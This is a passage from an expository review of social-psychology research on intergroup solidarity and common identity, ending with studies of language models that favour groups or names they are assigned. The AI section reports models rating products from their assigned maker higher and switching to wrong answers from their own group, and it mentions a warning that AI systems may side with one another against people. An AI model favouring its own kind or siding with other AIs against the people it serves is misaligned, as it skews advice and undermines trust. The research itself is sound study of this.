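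The next two experiments involved Asian Americans. Some read about past discrimination against Asian Americans and other minorities, described in terms that resembled current arguments about gay people. For example, opponents of interracial marriage had called it "immoral" and "unnatural". Others read about lupus, which is more common and severe among Asian Americans. In the larger experiment, with 102 participants, the discrimination article improved attitudes to gay men by 0.50 standard deviations and to lesbians by 0.48. Across all four experiments, the average effect was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.91.

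These results depend partly on the researchers' decision to exclude participants with extreme answers. If those participants are included, neither experiment with Asian Americans gives a significant result. Most answers were near the favourable end of the scale, so the researchers probably excluded the participants who were most hostile to gay people and whom a campaign for solidarity would most need to persuade.

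One of the articles also creates a problem for the same-dimension rule. It described bans on interracial marriage without mentioning gay people, and no participants mentioned gay people when they said what it was about. They took it to be about racism, so under the rule it should have made them less favourable to gay people, but they became more favourable, at least to gay men. Perhaps they noticed the parallel without mentioning it, or perhaps the tendency to look down on other groups is less reliable than the earlier experiments suggested.

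Cortland and colleagues then tested similarity on its own, with 188 straight White women. Half of them listed similarities between pairs of landscape pictures, a task meant to put them in the habit of looking for similarities. The others described the pictures one at a time. The women next read about either sexism or left-handedness, and rated their agreement with negative statements about Black people. Their average scores, on a scale where 7 is the most biased, were:

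| | Article on left-handedness | Article on sexism |
|---|---|---|
| Described single landscapes | 3.21 | 3.63 |
| Looked for similarities | 3.44 | 3.12 |

The top row shows the earlier finding again, with reminders of sexism increasing racial bias by 0.39 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.78, so the true effect could be close to zero. Among women who read about sexism, looking for similarities reduced bias by 0.48 standard deviations. But these women were not significantly more positive about Black people than the women who had read about left-handedness. A general habit of seeing similarities may therefore prevent hostility without creating solidarity.

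Similarity explains the evidence better than the same-dimension rule, but it isn't enough to unite groups when they compete for status. Craig and Brown describe an experiment in which Hispanic Americans read that their group was losing ground in education, politics and business, and that it was similar to Black Americans. These participants became more prejudiced against Black people than those who had read nothing. Reading that their group was gaining ground had the same effect. This suggests that any change in the groups' ranking can make people defensive, although only one study has tested this. In other experiments, Black and Asian Americans who learned that the Hispanic population would nearly double by 2060 became more supportive of exclusionary policies.

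The presence of the dominant group can also undermine solidarity. In a study by Shapiro and others, Black men evaluated a Native American job applicant. They expressed more prejudice when they thought that White men, on whom they depended in the experiment, would see their answers. Both minorities faced prejudice based on race, but the Black participants had something to gain from siding with the White men.

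Self-interest can also bring groups together. Asian Americans who met a White man with negative views of Black or Hispanic people expected him to be biased against Asian Americans too, and White women expected a racist man to be sexist. If the same people threaten both groups, each has a practical reason to support the other. Craig and Brown conclude that people more readily see another group's mistreatment as a threat to themselves than see their own mistreatment as a problem for others. If they are right, hearing about another group's mistreatment should build more solidarity than thinking about one's own.

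### Experiments on "people of color"

The political scientist Efrén Pérez, whose earlier experiment tested hostile rhetoric about immigration, has since studied whether minorities in the United States can unite as "people of color". *Taking Stock of Solidarity between People of Color* (Pérez, Vicuña and Ramos, 2023) combined five experiments with 3,252 Asian, Black, Latino, and Middle Eastern and North African adults. These samples are far larger than those in the experiments by Craig, Richeson and Cortland.

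Participants read about giant tortoises or about discrimination against a minority other than their own. One group of Latinos, for instance, read that many Americans still treat Black people as second-class citizens, "similar to many Latino people". Only 5 of the article's 246 words referred to Latinos. Participants then said how much solidarity they felt with people of color and whether minorities' problems differed too much for them to be allies. Finally, they rated policies that would help the group in the article, such as harsher penalties for hate crimes against Black people.

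| Participants | Group in the article | Effect on solidarity | Effect on policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Latinos | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Latino | Asians | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Middle Eastern and North African | Latinos | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Black | Latinos | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Latino | Black people | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| All five combined | | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The effects are in standard deviations. All ten are positive, and both combined effects are clearly distinguishable from zero, but only two of the five effects on policy support were significant. Of the five effects on solidarity, the two smallest narrowly missed the usual 5% standard (p-values of 0.065 and 0.059) and the other three were significant, although Pérez and colleagues describe all five as significant. There is good evidence for an average effect, but the effect is much smaller than the 0.64 that Cortland and colleagues reported.

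Pérez and colleagues argue that the articles increased solidarity, which then substantially increased support for the policies. They give the second link as 0.79, but this is a conversion of a correlation of 0.37 between solidarity and policy support. The articles moved solidarity by only 0.175 standard deviations, so the expected change in policy support through solidarity is:

0.175 × 0.366 = 0.064 standard deviations

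This is about two-fifths of the total effect on policy, if the whole correlation is causal. But people with liberal views may both express more solidarity and favour these policies, without one causing the other.

The articles may also have worked without any sense of a shared identity. Someone who has just read about hate crimes against Black people has an obvious reason to support harsher penalties for such crimes. Isolating the effect of similarity would require having some participants read the same article without the words that compare the two groups. None of the five experiments did this.

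Two later experiments, with 2,692 Black adults in total, tested whether solidarity affects policy views. Reading an article that compared discrimination against Latinos with discrimination against Black people raised solidarity by almost 0.4 standard deviations, about three times the effect in the earlier experiment with Black participants. Some participants then read a second article arguing that, because of the unique history of slavery, alliances with Latinos do not always make sense for Black people. If solidarity causes support for policies that help Latinos, this second article should have weakened the link between the two.

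The link became about a tenth weaker in each experiment, but neither change was significant. According to the supplementary materials for *Solidarity Between People of Color*, the researchers decided to pool the results after the first experiment missed significance and before they ran the second. The pooled effect was −0.07 standard deviations, which was significant only with a one-tailed test. This is weak evidence that solidarity changes policy views. Even a reliable result would leave room for doubt, because an argument against alliances could lower support most among people who were most favourable to begin with, for whatever reason.

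The experiments show that comparing two groups' mistreatment can increase expressed solidarity between them, at least for a few minutes. They did not test whether participants also became more attached to their own group, so the wider identity could have weakened the narrower one or existed alongside it.

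## The common ingroup identity model and its limits

When mistreated groups unite, the boundary between them and the dominant group remains. The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed redrawing that boundary to include both sides. Under their common ingroup identity model, people who come to see two groups as one larger group will favour former outsiders as they already favour their own group. If English-speaking and Welsh-speaking students in Wales thought of themselves mainly as members of the same university, each group should treat the other better.

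### How the model works

In minimal-group experiments, people favour their own group even when its members share only an arbitrary label. Gaertner and Dovidio tried to extend this favouritism to members of other groups rather than remove it.

*Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior*, by Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues, describes how members of two groups can come to think of one another as "we" instead of "us and them". This can begin when the groups start to share a goal or a fate, or when someone reminds them of a school, company or nation to which they all belong. People generally feel closer to members of their own group, help them more readily and assume that they are similar to themselves. After the change, former outsiders benefit from this treatment too.

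The new "we" can take two forms. With a single shared identity, the old groups stop mattering and everyone is just a student at the university. With a dual identity, people keep the old groups in mind as parts of the larger one, so the Welsh-speaking student is both a Welsh speaker and a member of the university. The single identity resembles assimilation, in which minorities adopt the majority's ways, and the dual identity resembles multiculturalism. Dovidio and his co-authors found that majorities tend to prefer the single identity and minorities the dual one.

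Gaertner and Dovidio expected that persuading people to see only individuals, not groups, would also reduce bias. Bias usually arises because people give their own group extra warmth, rather than because they actively dislike outsiders. When people stop thinking in groups, they withdraw that extra warmth from members of their own group, whereas expanding the group extends it to the newcomers. Both changes make treatment more equal, but only expansion should leave people liking one another more.

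### Experiments on merging groups

Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tested this prediction on 360 students at the University of Delaware. The students first worked in groups of three. Each group chose a name, imagined that its plane had crashed in the Minnesota woods in January, and agreed on how to rank ten salvaged items, such as a gun and a newspaper, by importance for survival.

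Each group then met another group of three in one of three conditions. In the one-group condition, the six students sat in alternating seats, chose a new joint name, agreed on a joint ranking and could qualify together for a $10 lottery. In the two-group condition, they sat on opposite sides of the table, kept their old names and competed for the lottery. In the third condition, each student sat at a separate table under a personal nickname and competed alone.

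Afterwards, the students rated one another from 1 to 7 on how likeable, honest, cooperative and valuable they were. The average ratings were:

| | Own original group | Other original group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 |
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 |
| Separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 |

Merging the groups reduced the difference by 0.32 points, of which 0.23 came from higher ratings of former outsiders. Separating everyone also reduced it, but by lowering ratings of all the students, especially those from the rater's own group. Gaertner and Dovidio broadly predicted this pattern, although they had not expected separation to lower the ratings of former outsiders.

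The students also said whom they would choose as leader in a real emergency. Excluding votes for themselves, unbiased students would have chosen someone from their original group 40% of the time. They did so 37% of the time in merged groups, 53% in groups that stayed apart and 54% among separate individuals.

It is less clear that the new identity caused these changes, because the conditions differed in seating, names, cooperation and prizes all at once. The merged students had also just heard that they had beaten another team, and winning together might make anyone more generous. The other students did not learn their results until the end. Gaertner and colleagues replied that success should then have raised ratings of the original group too, which it did not. They also cited an earlier experiment in which mixed seating alone made people feel more like one group and reduced bias in their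 choice of leader.

In the merged condition, students who felt more strongly that the six were one group also rated former outsiders more highly, with a correlation of 0.25. This fits the model, but liking the former outsiders may instead have made students more willing to say that everyone felt like one group.

Dovidio and Gaertner later tested whether merging groups affects helping as well as ratings. Participants who had worked in merged or separate groups heard a recording of a woman who had fallen ill and needed posters put up for her project. When the groups stayed separate, participants agreed to put up an average of 4.83 posters if she came from their own group and 2.25 if she came from the other. When the groups had merged, the averages were 3.08 if she came from their original group and 3.92 if she came from the other.

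The bias against outsiders disappeared, but the average of the two figures hardly changed (3.54 before and 3.50 after). Merging the groups seems to have shifted help from former insiders to former outsiders without increasing it overall, which fits the model less well than the 1989 ratings do.

### Experiments with real identities

These laboratory groups had existed for only minutes, but Nier, Gaertner and colleagues (2001), in *Changing Interracial Evaluations and Behavior*, tested the model on identities people already had. Black and White interviewers approached fans outside the University of Delaware's football stadium and asked to interview them about food preferences. Each interviewer wore a hat from either Delaware or the visiting university, so the hat matched the fan's own team only some of the time.

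According to Dovidio and colleagues, White fans agreed to 59% of requests from Black interviewers who shared their university and 36% from those who did not. For White interviewers, the figures were 44% and 37%, which did not differ significantly. The sample included too few Black fans to analyse.

A shared university helped the Black interviewers, but the experiment does not show that it reduced racial bias. White fans helped Black and White interviewers from the rival university at almost the same rate (36% and 37%), so there was no racial gap to reduce. When the university matched, they were more willing to help Black interviewers than White ones. Some fans may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and a matching hat may have made it harder to justify refusing. Answering questions about food also takes little effort, so the result may not apply to decisions about jobs or housing.

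In *Identity and Emergency Intervention* (2005), Levine, Prosser and colleagues ran a more demanding test in England. They recruited 45 male students who supported Manchester United, but didn't tell them that this was why they had been chosen. Each student answered questions about his team and then walked to another building, supposedly to watch a video. On the way, he saw a runner slip on a grass bank, clutch his ankle and cry out. The runner, who was working for the researchers, wore a Manchester United shirt, a plain shirt or the shirt of Liverpool, United's bitter rivals.

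In a second experiment, 32 other United supporters answered questions about being football fans in general before they saw the same accident. Hidden observers recorded who stopped to help. Leaving out students who did not seem to notice the accident, the numbers who helped were:

| Identity the questions emphasized | United shirt | Liverpool shirt | Plain shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester United supporter | 12 of 13 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 12 |
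| Football fan | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 9 |

Answering questions about being a football fan therefore seems to have made the students more willing to help a rival fan. They did not know they were being tested, and the experiment measured their behavior rather than their reported attitudes.

The evidence for the change is weaker than it looks in the table, because the samples are small. Help for the Liverpool supporter rose from 3 in 10 to 7 in 10, but by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time. The researchers also ran the two experiments separately instead of randomly assigning students to one or the other. Students in the second experiment identified less strongly with United, perhaps because they answered that question only after learning that the accident was fake. The evidence within the second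 experiment is stronger, as football fans there were significantly more likely to help a Liverpool supporter than a man in a plain shirt.

### When a merger threatens a valued group

People often value what makes their group different, and merging it into a larger group can threaten that difference. Hornsey and Hogg (2000), in *Subgroup Relations*, studied two subgroups of university students, those in humanities and those in maths and science. In an experiment with 178 participants, they varied whether the task drew attention to the shared category, to the two subgroups, to both or to neither. Bias was lowest when the task drew attention to both and highest when it drew attention only to the shared category. A second experiment with 135 participants found the same pattern.

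This result for a single shared identity is the opposite of what the 1989 experiment found. The most likely reason is that the groups in that experiment had little to lose beyond a name they had invented minutes before. A humanities student may have chosen her subject years ago and built friendships around it. If someone tells her that only her identity as a student matters, she can restore the difference by favouring other humanities students. Dovidio and colleagues accept that this reaction is strongest among people who identify strongly with their original group.

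This is a particular problem for groups that face discrimination. If discrimination strengthens identification, as the rejection-identification model claims, the members whose identification it strengthens will be the least willing to give up their group for a larger one. Even if the average effect is small, these members may be the group's leaders and organizers, whose support a merger would need.

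Gaertner and Dovidio can reply that their model already includes dual identity, which lets people keep the group identity they value. Hornsey and Hogg's results support that option. But this reply makes the model harder to test. If less bias under a single identity supports the model, and more bias only shows that people needed a dual identity, no result could contradict it. To make a testable prediction, Gaertner and Dovidio would have to specify in advance which form of identity will work for which groups.

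### Whose standards define the shared group

A shared category can also give people a new reason to look down on another group within it. In 1999, the psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel argued that people judge another group by comparing it with their idea of a typical member of the category both groups share. People tend to base that idea on their own group, a tendency Mummendey and Wenzel called ingroup projection.

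An English student might imagine a typical British person as someone who speaks only English. If he thinks of Welsh speakers as a separate people, he sees their language as just different, but once he thinks of everyone as British, speaking Welsh in a shop can look to him like a failure to be properly British. A Welsh-speaking student may see using two languages as a normal part of being British, but his idea of Britishness is more likely to match what schools and employers expect.

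*The Ingroup as Pars Pro Toto* (Wenzel, Mummendey and colleagues, 2003) reported two studies supporting this account. Both were correlational, so people who already disliked an outgroup may have been reluctant to call it typical of the shared category. Research that Dovidio and colleagues cite suggests that majorities also project more than minorities do. A single shared identity may therefore lead a minority to expect equal membership while the majority expects the minority to conform.

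The model's defenders can answer that the shared category does not need a single standard. According to *The Legacy of European Social Psychology*, a history of the field from the European Association of Social Psychology, people rate an outgroup more positively when they see the shared category as more diverse. If the English student thought of Britain as a country of several languages, Welsh would no longer look like a departure from the norm. This is a good answer in principle, but the majority has to accept the more diverse picture, and simply reminding people that they are all British may strengthen the narrow one.

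### New outsiders

A broader group identity still excludes some people. In Levine and colleagues' second experiment, the injured man in the plain shirt did not benefit from the students' broader identity as football fans. Only two of the nine students who noticed him stopped to help.

Sometimes a shared identity leaves the people it excludes worse off than before. *Cooperation and Conflict within Groups* (Dovidio, Saguy and Shnabel, 2009) cites research by Kessler and Mummendey on German reunification. Emphasizing a common German identity was associated with better relations between East and West Germans, but also with more bias against people from other European countries.

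Many of the experiments that support the model included a rival, so they do not rule out this problem. Gaertner and colleagues told their merged groups that they were competing against six students in another building. The fans at the Delaware stadium were about to watch a match against another university. These shared identities may have worked partly because people shared an opponent. A government that unites its citizens in the same way could make life harder for foreigners.

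Gaertner and Dovidio never claimed that a common identity would leave no outsiders. The man in the plain shirt was at most slightly less likely to get help than in the first experiment, where 4 of 12 students helped him. People can also form a wide "we" without a human rival. University of Sussex's *Effects of social identity on responses to mass emergency evacuation (ESRC project)* describes crowds of football fans who, during emergencies, came to feel united with everyone in danger, whichever team they supported. But discrimination, unlike a shared danger, affects only some people, so it is a poor basis for unity with those who escape it.

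### Whether harmony weakens the challenge to inequality

A more political objection is that a shared identity may improve relations between groups while leaving jobs, housing and power as unequal as before. If members of a disadvantaged group come to like and trust the dominant group, they may stop noticing inequality or pressing for change.

Dominant groups have an interest in this outcome. Dovidio and colleagues (2009) describe experiments in which researchers gave one laboratory group control over research credits that everyone wanted. Before the two groups met, members of the powerful group preferred to talk about what the groups had in common than about the difference in power. Members of the other group were equally interested in both. The researchers found similar preferences among Ashkenazi and Mizrahi Jews in Israel, who differ in status. CORDIS, the European Commission's research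 database, reports the same contrast from a project that included Ethiopian and Ashkenazi Jews in Israel and Latinos in the United States.

In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Saguy, Tausch, Dovidio and Pratto tested how conversations between groups affect a disadvantaged group's expectations. They split students into two groups and gave one control over course credits. The groups met to discuss either their similarities or their differences, and then the powerful group divided the credits.

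Students in the disadvantaged group who had talked about similarities expected a fairer division than those who had talked about differences. *The Irony of Harmony*, a summary of the research from the Association for Psychological Science, attributes this to their liking the other group more and paying less attention to the inequality. But the powerful group favoured itself after either conversation, and was no fairer after talking about similarities.

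This result weakens the case for the model because favouritism did not spread to the former outsiders where it mattered most. Warmer attitudes often don't change behaviour. Dovidio and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which White people's racial prejudice correlated at only 0.32 with discrimination against Black people.

The experiment is limited as evidence about politics. It compared two kinds of conversation, so talking about differences may have made people unusually suspicious, rather than talking about similarities making them unusually trusting. The students also had no chance to learn from experience, whereas people in a workplace who expected fair treatment and did not get it would expect less the next time.

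Saguy and her co-authors also surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those with more Jewish friends thought that Jews were fairer to Arabs, and people who thought so supported social change less. Friendship may have led to these views, but Arabs who already trusted Jews may also have been more likely to befriend them.

### The evidence from 98 studies of contact

*Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) covers 98 studies, with 213,085 participants, on how contact with an advantaged group relates to disadvantaged people's support for change. More contact was associated with slightly less perceived injustice (−0.07), less collective action such as protests and petitions (−0.06), and less support for policies that would help the group (−0.07). The result for collective action could be due to chance.

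These correlations are very small. Reimer and Sengupta estimated that a study would need at least 2,542 participants to have a good chance of detecting the link with perceived injustice, but the typical sample had 287. They also estimated that, depending on the outcome, between a quarter and just over a third of studies would find a link in the opposite direction. Contact can make inequality more visible. In one study they describe, Inuit who had more exposure to other Canadians perceived more discrimination against Inuit.

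The correlation between contact and perceived injustice was stronger, at −0.13, in studies that measured friendly, direct contact among adults. Such contact is closer to what the harmony objection is about, but it still accounts for less than 2% of the variation in perceived injustice.

Reimer and Sengupta then considered whether people with more positive contact with an advantaged group demand less change only because they have suffered less. People who have many good experiences with such a group tend to have somewhat fewer bad ones, and insults and unfair treatment may lead people to demand change. In the studies that measured both kinds of contact, positive contact was no longer reliably associated with any of the three outcomes after the researchers controlled for negative contact. Negative contact was associated with all three, with correlations of 0.14 for perceived injustice, 0.11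 for collective action and 0.04 for policy support.

This finding seems to answer the harmony objection, but a simple calculation suggests that controlling for negative contact made little difference. Positive and negative contact had a correlation of only −0.16. The correlation between positive contact and each outcome before the adjustment should be roughly the adjusted figure plus the part that runs through negative contact:

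- perceived injustice: −0.05 + (0.14 × −0.16) = −0.07
- collective action: 0.00 + (0.11 × −0.16) = −0.02
- policy support: 0.03 + (0.04 × −0.16) = +0.02

For perceived injustice, negative contact explains about 0.02 of the original −0.07 link with positive contact. The interval around the remaining −0.05 just includes zero, but Reimer and Sengupta estimate a 95% probability that the link is truly negative. For the other two outcomes, the studies that measured both kinds of contact seem to have found almost no link with positive contact even before accounting for negative contact. If so, the difference from the main results comes mostly from which studies were included. The calculation is only approximate because it uses averages from studies that varied a good deal.

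The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that friendly contact does little to weaken demands for change, but weaker evidence that it does nothing. It also leaves the direction of cause open, because 126 of the 140 samples came from surveys that questioned people only once, and only two came from experiments. Activists may avoid friendships with members of the dominant group, and better-off members of a minority may both meet more of the majority and experience less injustice.

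It also tests contact rather than shared identity. A Black employee can have several White friends at work and still think that race matters there. The danger Saguy and her colleagues identified, that talk of similarity distracts people from inequality, could be greater than the effect of contact in general. Their laboratory experiment is still the more direct evidence on that point, although it measured expectations of fairness rather than protest.

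Contact may also influence the people who hold power. The psychologist Linda Tropp cites a survey which found that White South Africans who had more positive contact with Black people were more supportive of policies to help them. Equality might then advance even if contact made Black South Africans slightly less insistent on it. But this finding is also a correlation, and supporting a policy in a survey takes less sacrifice than giving up course credits.

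### When people stop believing in a shared identity

In the 1989 experiment, the six students shared more than a name. They sat at one table and would qualify for the lottery together or not at all. An organization that announces a shared identity but continues to discriminate offers only the name. If an employer tells staff that they are one team but promotes only English speakers, Welsh speakers can judge that claim better from the promotions than from the slogan, because an employer can repeat a slogan without treating anyone differently. The promotions also remind everyone which group each person belongs to, so they restore the boundary that the slogan was supposed to remove.

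People also have reason to doubt an appeal to unity when it comes from a powerful group. Such groups tend to prefer talking about similarities, so a disadvantaged listener may reasonably suspect that the appeal is a way to avoid discussing inequality. Dovidio and colleagues (2009) argue that enthusiasm for a "color-blind" society in American media can work like this, because talking about "all Americans" draws attention away from racial inequality.

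The survey of Russian speakers in Estonia, Finland and Norway fits this account, since those who perceived more discrimination trusted the majority less and identified less with the nation. But the disadvantaged students in Saguy's experiment trusted the other group to be fair, even though that group controlled the credits throughout. People may accept talk of unity at first and reject it only after it has disappointed them. If so, researchers would see mostly distrust in surveys, but mostly hope in experiments too short for that disappointment to occur.

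If so, an organization that wants a shared identity to last should change how it treats people before announcing that they are all one group. Dovidio, Saguy and Shnabel cite evidence that mentoring minorities and making particular offices responsible for diversity bring more minorities into management than programmes designed mainly to raise awareness do.

### Dual identity as a remedy

A dual identity could avoid several of these problems. It lets people keep a group they value and stay aware of the difference between the groups, so they can still compare how each is treated. Dovidio, Saguy and Shnabel cite studies in which members of disadvantaged groups trusted an organization more, and were more committed to it, when they felt it respected their subgroup. Among the Russian speakers, identifying as Russian and identifying with the nation were both associated with greater willingness to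 defend Russian speakers' rights. This suggests that people can belong to a country and still challenge it, although a single survey cannot show that either identity makes people act.

The difficulty is how majorities react. Dovidio and colleagues report an experiment in which White students at Colgate University in New York State watched an interview with a Black student, who followed a script designed to make him likeable. At the end, depending on the condition, he described himself as primarily a Colgate student, a Black person, a Black Colgate student or a unique individual. The White students then completed a measure of prejudice against Black people in general and received a letter asking for volunteers to help a Black student organization.

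| How he described himself | Prejudice score | Hours volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Colgate student | 1.68 | 0.85 |
| Unique individual | 2.32 | 0.55 |
| Black Colgate student | 2.47 | 0.30 |
| Black person | 2.24 | 0.25 |

Presenting a dual identity barely helped him. White students who heard him call himself a Black Colgate student offered about as little time as those who heard him call himself a Black person, and their prejudice scores were no lower.

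In a follow-up experiment, the Black student had fallen behind on his final project because of pneumonia and needed help putting up posters. White students offered to put up an average of 2.73 posters if he had called himself only a Colgate student, but about half a poster if he had mentioned being Black, whether or not he also mentioned Colgate. They felt more sympathy for him when he mentioned only Colgate, which explained part of the difference.

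Ingroup projection could explain this reaction. If White students think of a typical Colgate student as White, "Black Colgate student" may sound like qualified membership. They may also have heard it as criticism of a university they thought of as colour-blind. Dovidio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people dislike any description other than the one they prefer, or only descriptions that sound exclusive. They did not test how Black students react to White students who stress their race, because such a statement would suggest white supremacy.

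A study in Portugal, which Dovidio and colleagues also cite, found the reverse pattern among children. A dual identity tended to reduce bias among White Portuguese children, while a single identity worked better for Black Portuguese children. Many of the Black children came from families that had recently arrived from Africa, and they may have wanted above all to be accepted as Portuguese. The White children may have found it reassuring that the groups remained distinct. This counts against a general rule that minorities prefer a dual identity and majorities prefer a single one.

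Saguy and her co-authors suggested a related remedy, that meetings between groups should cover both what the groups share and the inequality between them, a subject powerful groups prefer to avoid. The evidence is limited but encouraging. Reimer and Sengupta cite two experiments in which friendly contact made disadvantaged people more willing to take collective action, provided that the advantaged person called the inequality illegitimate or expressed support for change.

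## Whether language models favour a group they are told they belong to

A language model may favour a group it is told it belongs to, even though it has no childhood, friends or home town to tie it to one, because it learns from human writing. Developers first train a "base" model to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. People often write warmly about their own side and harshly about others, so a model that predicts their writing well may reproduce that pattern. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This later training may weaken the pattern.

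The simplest test of whether a language model favours its assigned group resembles the minimal-group experiments. Before anyone has treated the group badly, researchers give the model a group label and see whether its answers change.

### "We are" and "they are"

For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models write 2,000 sentences each, half beginning "We are" and half "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models that could complete the bare phrase, 52 wrote more positive sentences after "We are" and 50 wrote more negative sentences after "They are".

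On average, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the percentage differences in probability are smaller. For instance, if 30% of "they" sentences were positive, 93% higher odds would mean that about 45% of "we" sentences were positive.

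The web text that developers use for training has a similar slant, with odds 68% higher for positive "we" sentences and 70% higher for negative "they" sentences. To test whether such text causes the bias, Hu and colleagues trained several older models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats. The models' figure for positive "we" sentences rose from 86% to 361%, and their figure for negative "they" sentences rose from 83% to 550%. When the researchers repeated this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after deleting the positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences from the posts, the bias ended up close to its original level or below it.

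Assistant training generally reduced the bias but did not remove it. In records of real conversations, the models' "we" sentences still had 80% higher odds of being positive than their "they" sentences, and their "they" sentences had 57% higher odds of being negative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, found bias in the same direction in nearly all of ten Chinese models, though many of the differences in odds were below 20%.

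These studies are good evidence that models pick up a pattern of group loyalty from text, but weaker evidence that a model treats any group as its own, because nobody told the models who "we" were. Companies and clubs introduce themselves with "We are", usually in flattering terms. One GPT-2 sentence, for example, described "a group of talented young people". A model can continue such a sentence convincingly without favouring any group.

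### Assigned and true identities

A better test is to tell a model who it is and then vary the identity it is given. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) did this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* with a word-pairing task. The model received a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and wrote one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, beside each word.

On its public website, OpenAI's GPT-4o favoured GPT over Google's Gemini in 98% of its pairings. Through the programming interface that software developers use, it did so in 53%, no different from chance. The researchers suspected that the results differed because hidden instructions on the website tell the model that it is ChatGPT, while the programming interface supplies no identity unless the developer adds one.

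The researchers therefore added one line of instructions. When they correctly told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, 94% of the pairings favoured GPT. When they falsely told it that it was Gemini, almost every pairing favoured Gemini and only 0.2% favoured GPT. The preference followed the assigned identity. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less completely. Against GPT, it favoured Gemini in 99% of pairings under its true identity and 56% when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT.

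The preference also extended to the company behind the assigned name. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of pairings when told it was ChatGPT, but in only 10% when told it was Gemini. When Lehr and colleagues told the models that they were "Kingo", a fictional model, the models favoured Kingo and its fictional maker. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model, so merely mentioning a name did not produce the effect.

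Assigned identities also changed ratings in realistic decisions. GPT-4o rated the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave an average of 4.77 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it gave 4.57 for GPT and 5.12 for Gemini. Across 24 such comparisons, which also covered job candidates and security software, the option linked to the assigned identity scored significantly higher in 20. Most of the differences were under a quarter of a point, but they could still decide a close choice.

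This preference for a name and the company behind it is narrower than loyalty to a group, but it shows that a small cue is enough to make a model favour one side. The teenagers in the minimal-group experiments also accepted an arbitrary label, but a single sentence could not have convinced them that they were someone else.

### Whose wrong answers models accept

Group labels also affect which answers models accept. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on nine tasks that ranged from comparing lines to science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, the researchers showed it the question again with answers from seven other "participants", who all chose the same wrong option. The researchers scripted these participants' answers and assigned their group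 labels.

With no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then added one sentence about the model's own group and a label beside each participant. The models' average rates of switching were:

| The two groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |
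| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |

Soffer and colleagues emphasize the 17.4%, the largest increase for any ingroup, and warn that AI systems may side with one another against people. The gaps suggest a less alarming conclusion, because whether the majority was AI or human made less difference than either of the other two divisions, and less than half as much as the meaningless division between Blue and Green. The models also followed human majorities about as often as unlabelled ones (11.8% against 13.3%, not a significant difference).

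One explanation the researchers offer is that assistant training rewards taking human input seriously. Another is that the models already assumed unlabelled participants were human, in which case the first row compares AI participants with human ones. The models might also have followed AI assistants because they judged them reliable, since such systems tend to do well on science questions. Reliability can't explain the result for Blue and Green, because those labels don't indicate who is likely to be right.

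The effects were in the same direction as in people but smaller. Dominic Abrams and others published a similar experiment with people in 1990. Participants' agreement with an obviously wrong answer rose from 32% to 58% when the answer came from their own group and fell to 8% when it came from another group.

Models and people differed more in how they responded to an ally. In Solomon Asch's conformity studies in the 1950s, one other person who gave the right answer cut agreement with the majority from about 32% to 5.5%. When Soffer and colleagues had one participant answer correctly, it made almost no difference if that participant belonged to the same group as the majority. But when the majority came from the model's own group and the correct participant came from the other, the rate of switching to the wrong answer rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of group. The lone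 outsider may have made the group boundary more prominent, much as self-categorization theory would predict for people, since a list of seven identical labels includes no other group to contrast with the model's own.

Most of these effects faded when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Without labels, switching fell to 6.7%. It was 8.1% when the majority came from the model's own group and 5.6% when it came from another group, and neither rate differed significantly from the rate without labels. A small effect remained for Blue and Green. Since many current models reason before they answer by default, the larger figures may overstate how much labels influence them. The effects could return if companies turn reasoning off to save money.

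In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and two other models a detailed persona and showed them two wrong answers, one from an invented character with a similar persona and one from a character with a very different one. The models accepted the similar character's answer more often, and this bias almost disappeared when the researchers removed the persona descriptions. But people with similar jobs and interests may also have similar knowledge, so the models could have been using similarity as a rough guide to expertise as well as a sign of group membership.

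### Dividing points and building trust

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted the original points task in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. Their 64 agents (language models that act on their own within a simulation) belonged to two groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, which ran from most favourable to one recipient to most favourable to the other. When one recipient came from each group, the agents shifted towards options that favoured their own group. They did so under three payoff schemes, which varied how much the other group lost for each point their own group gained.

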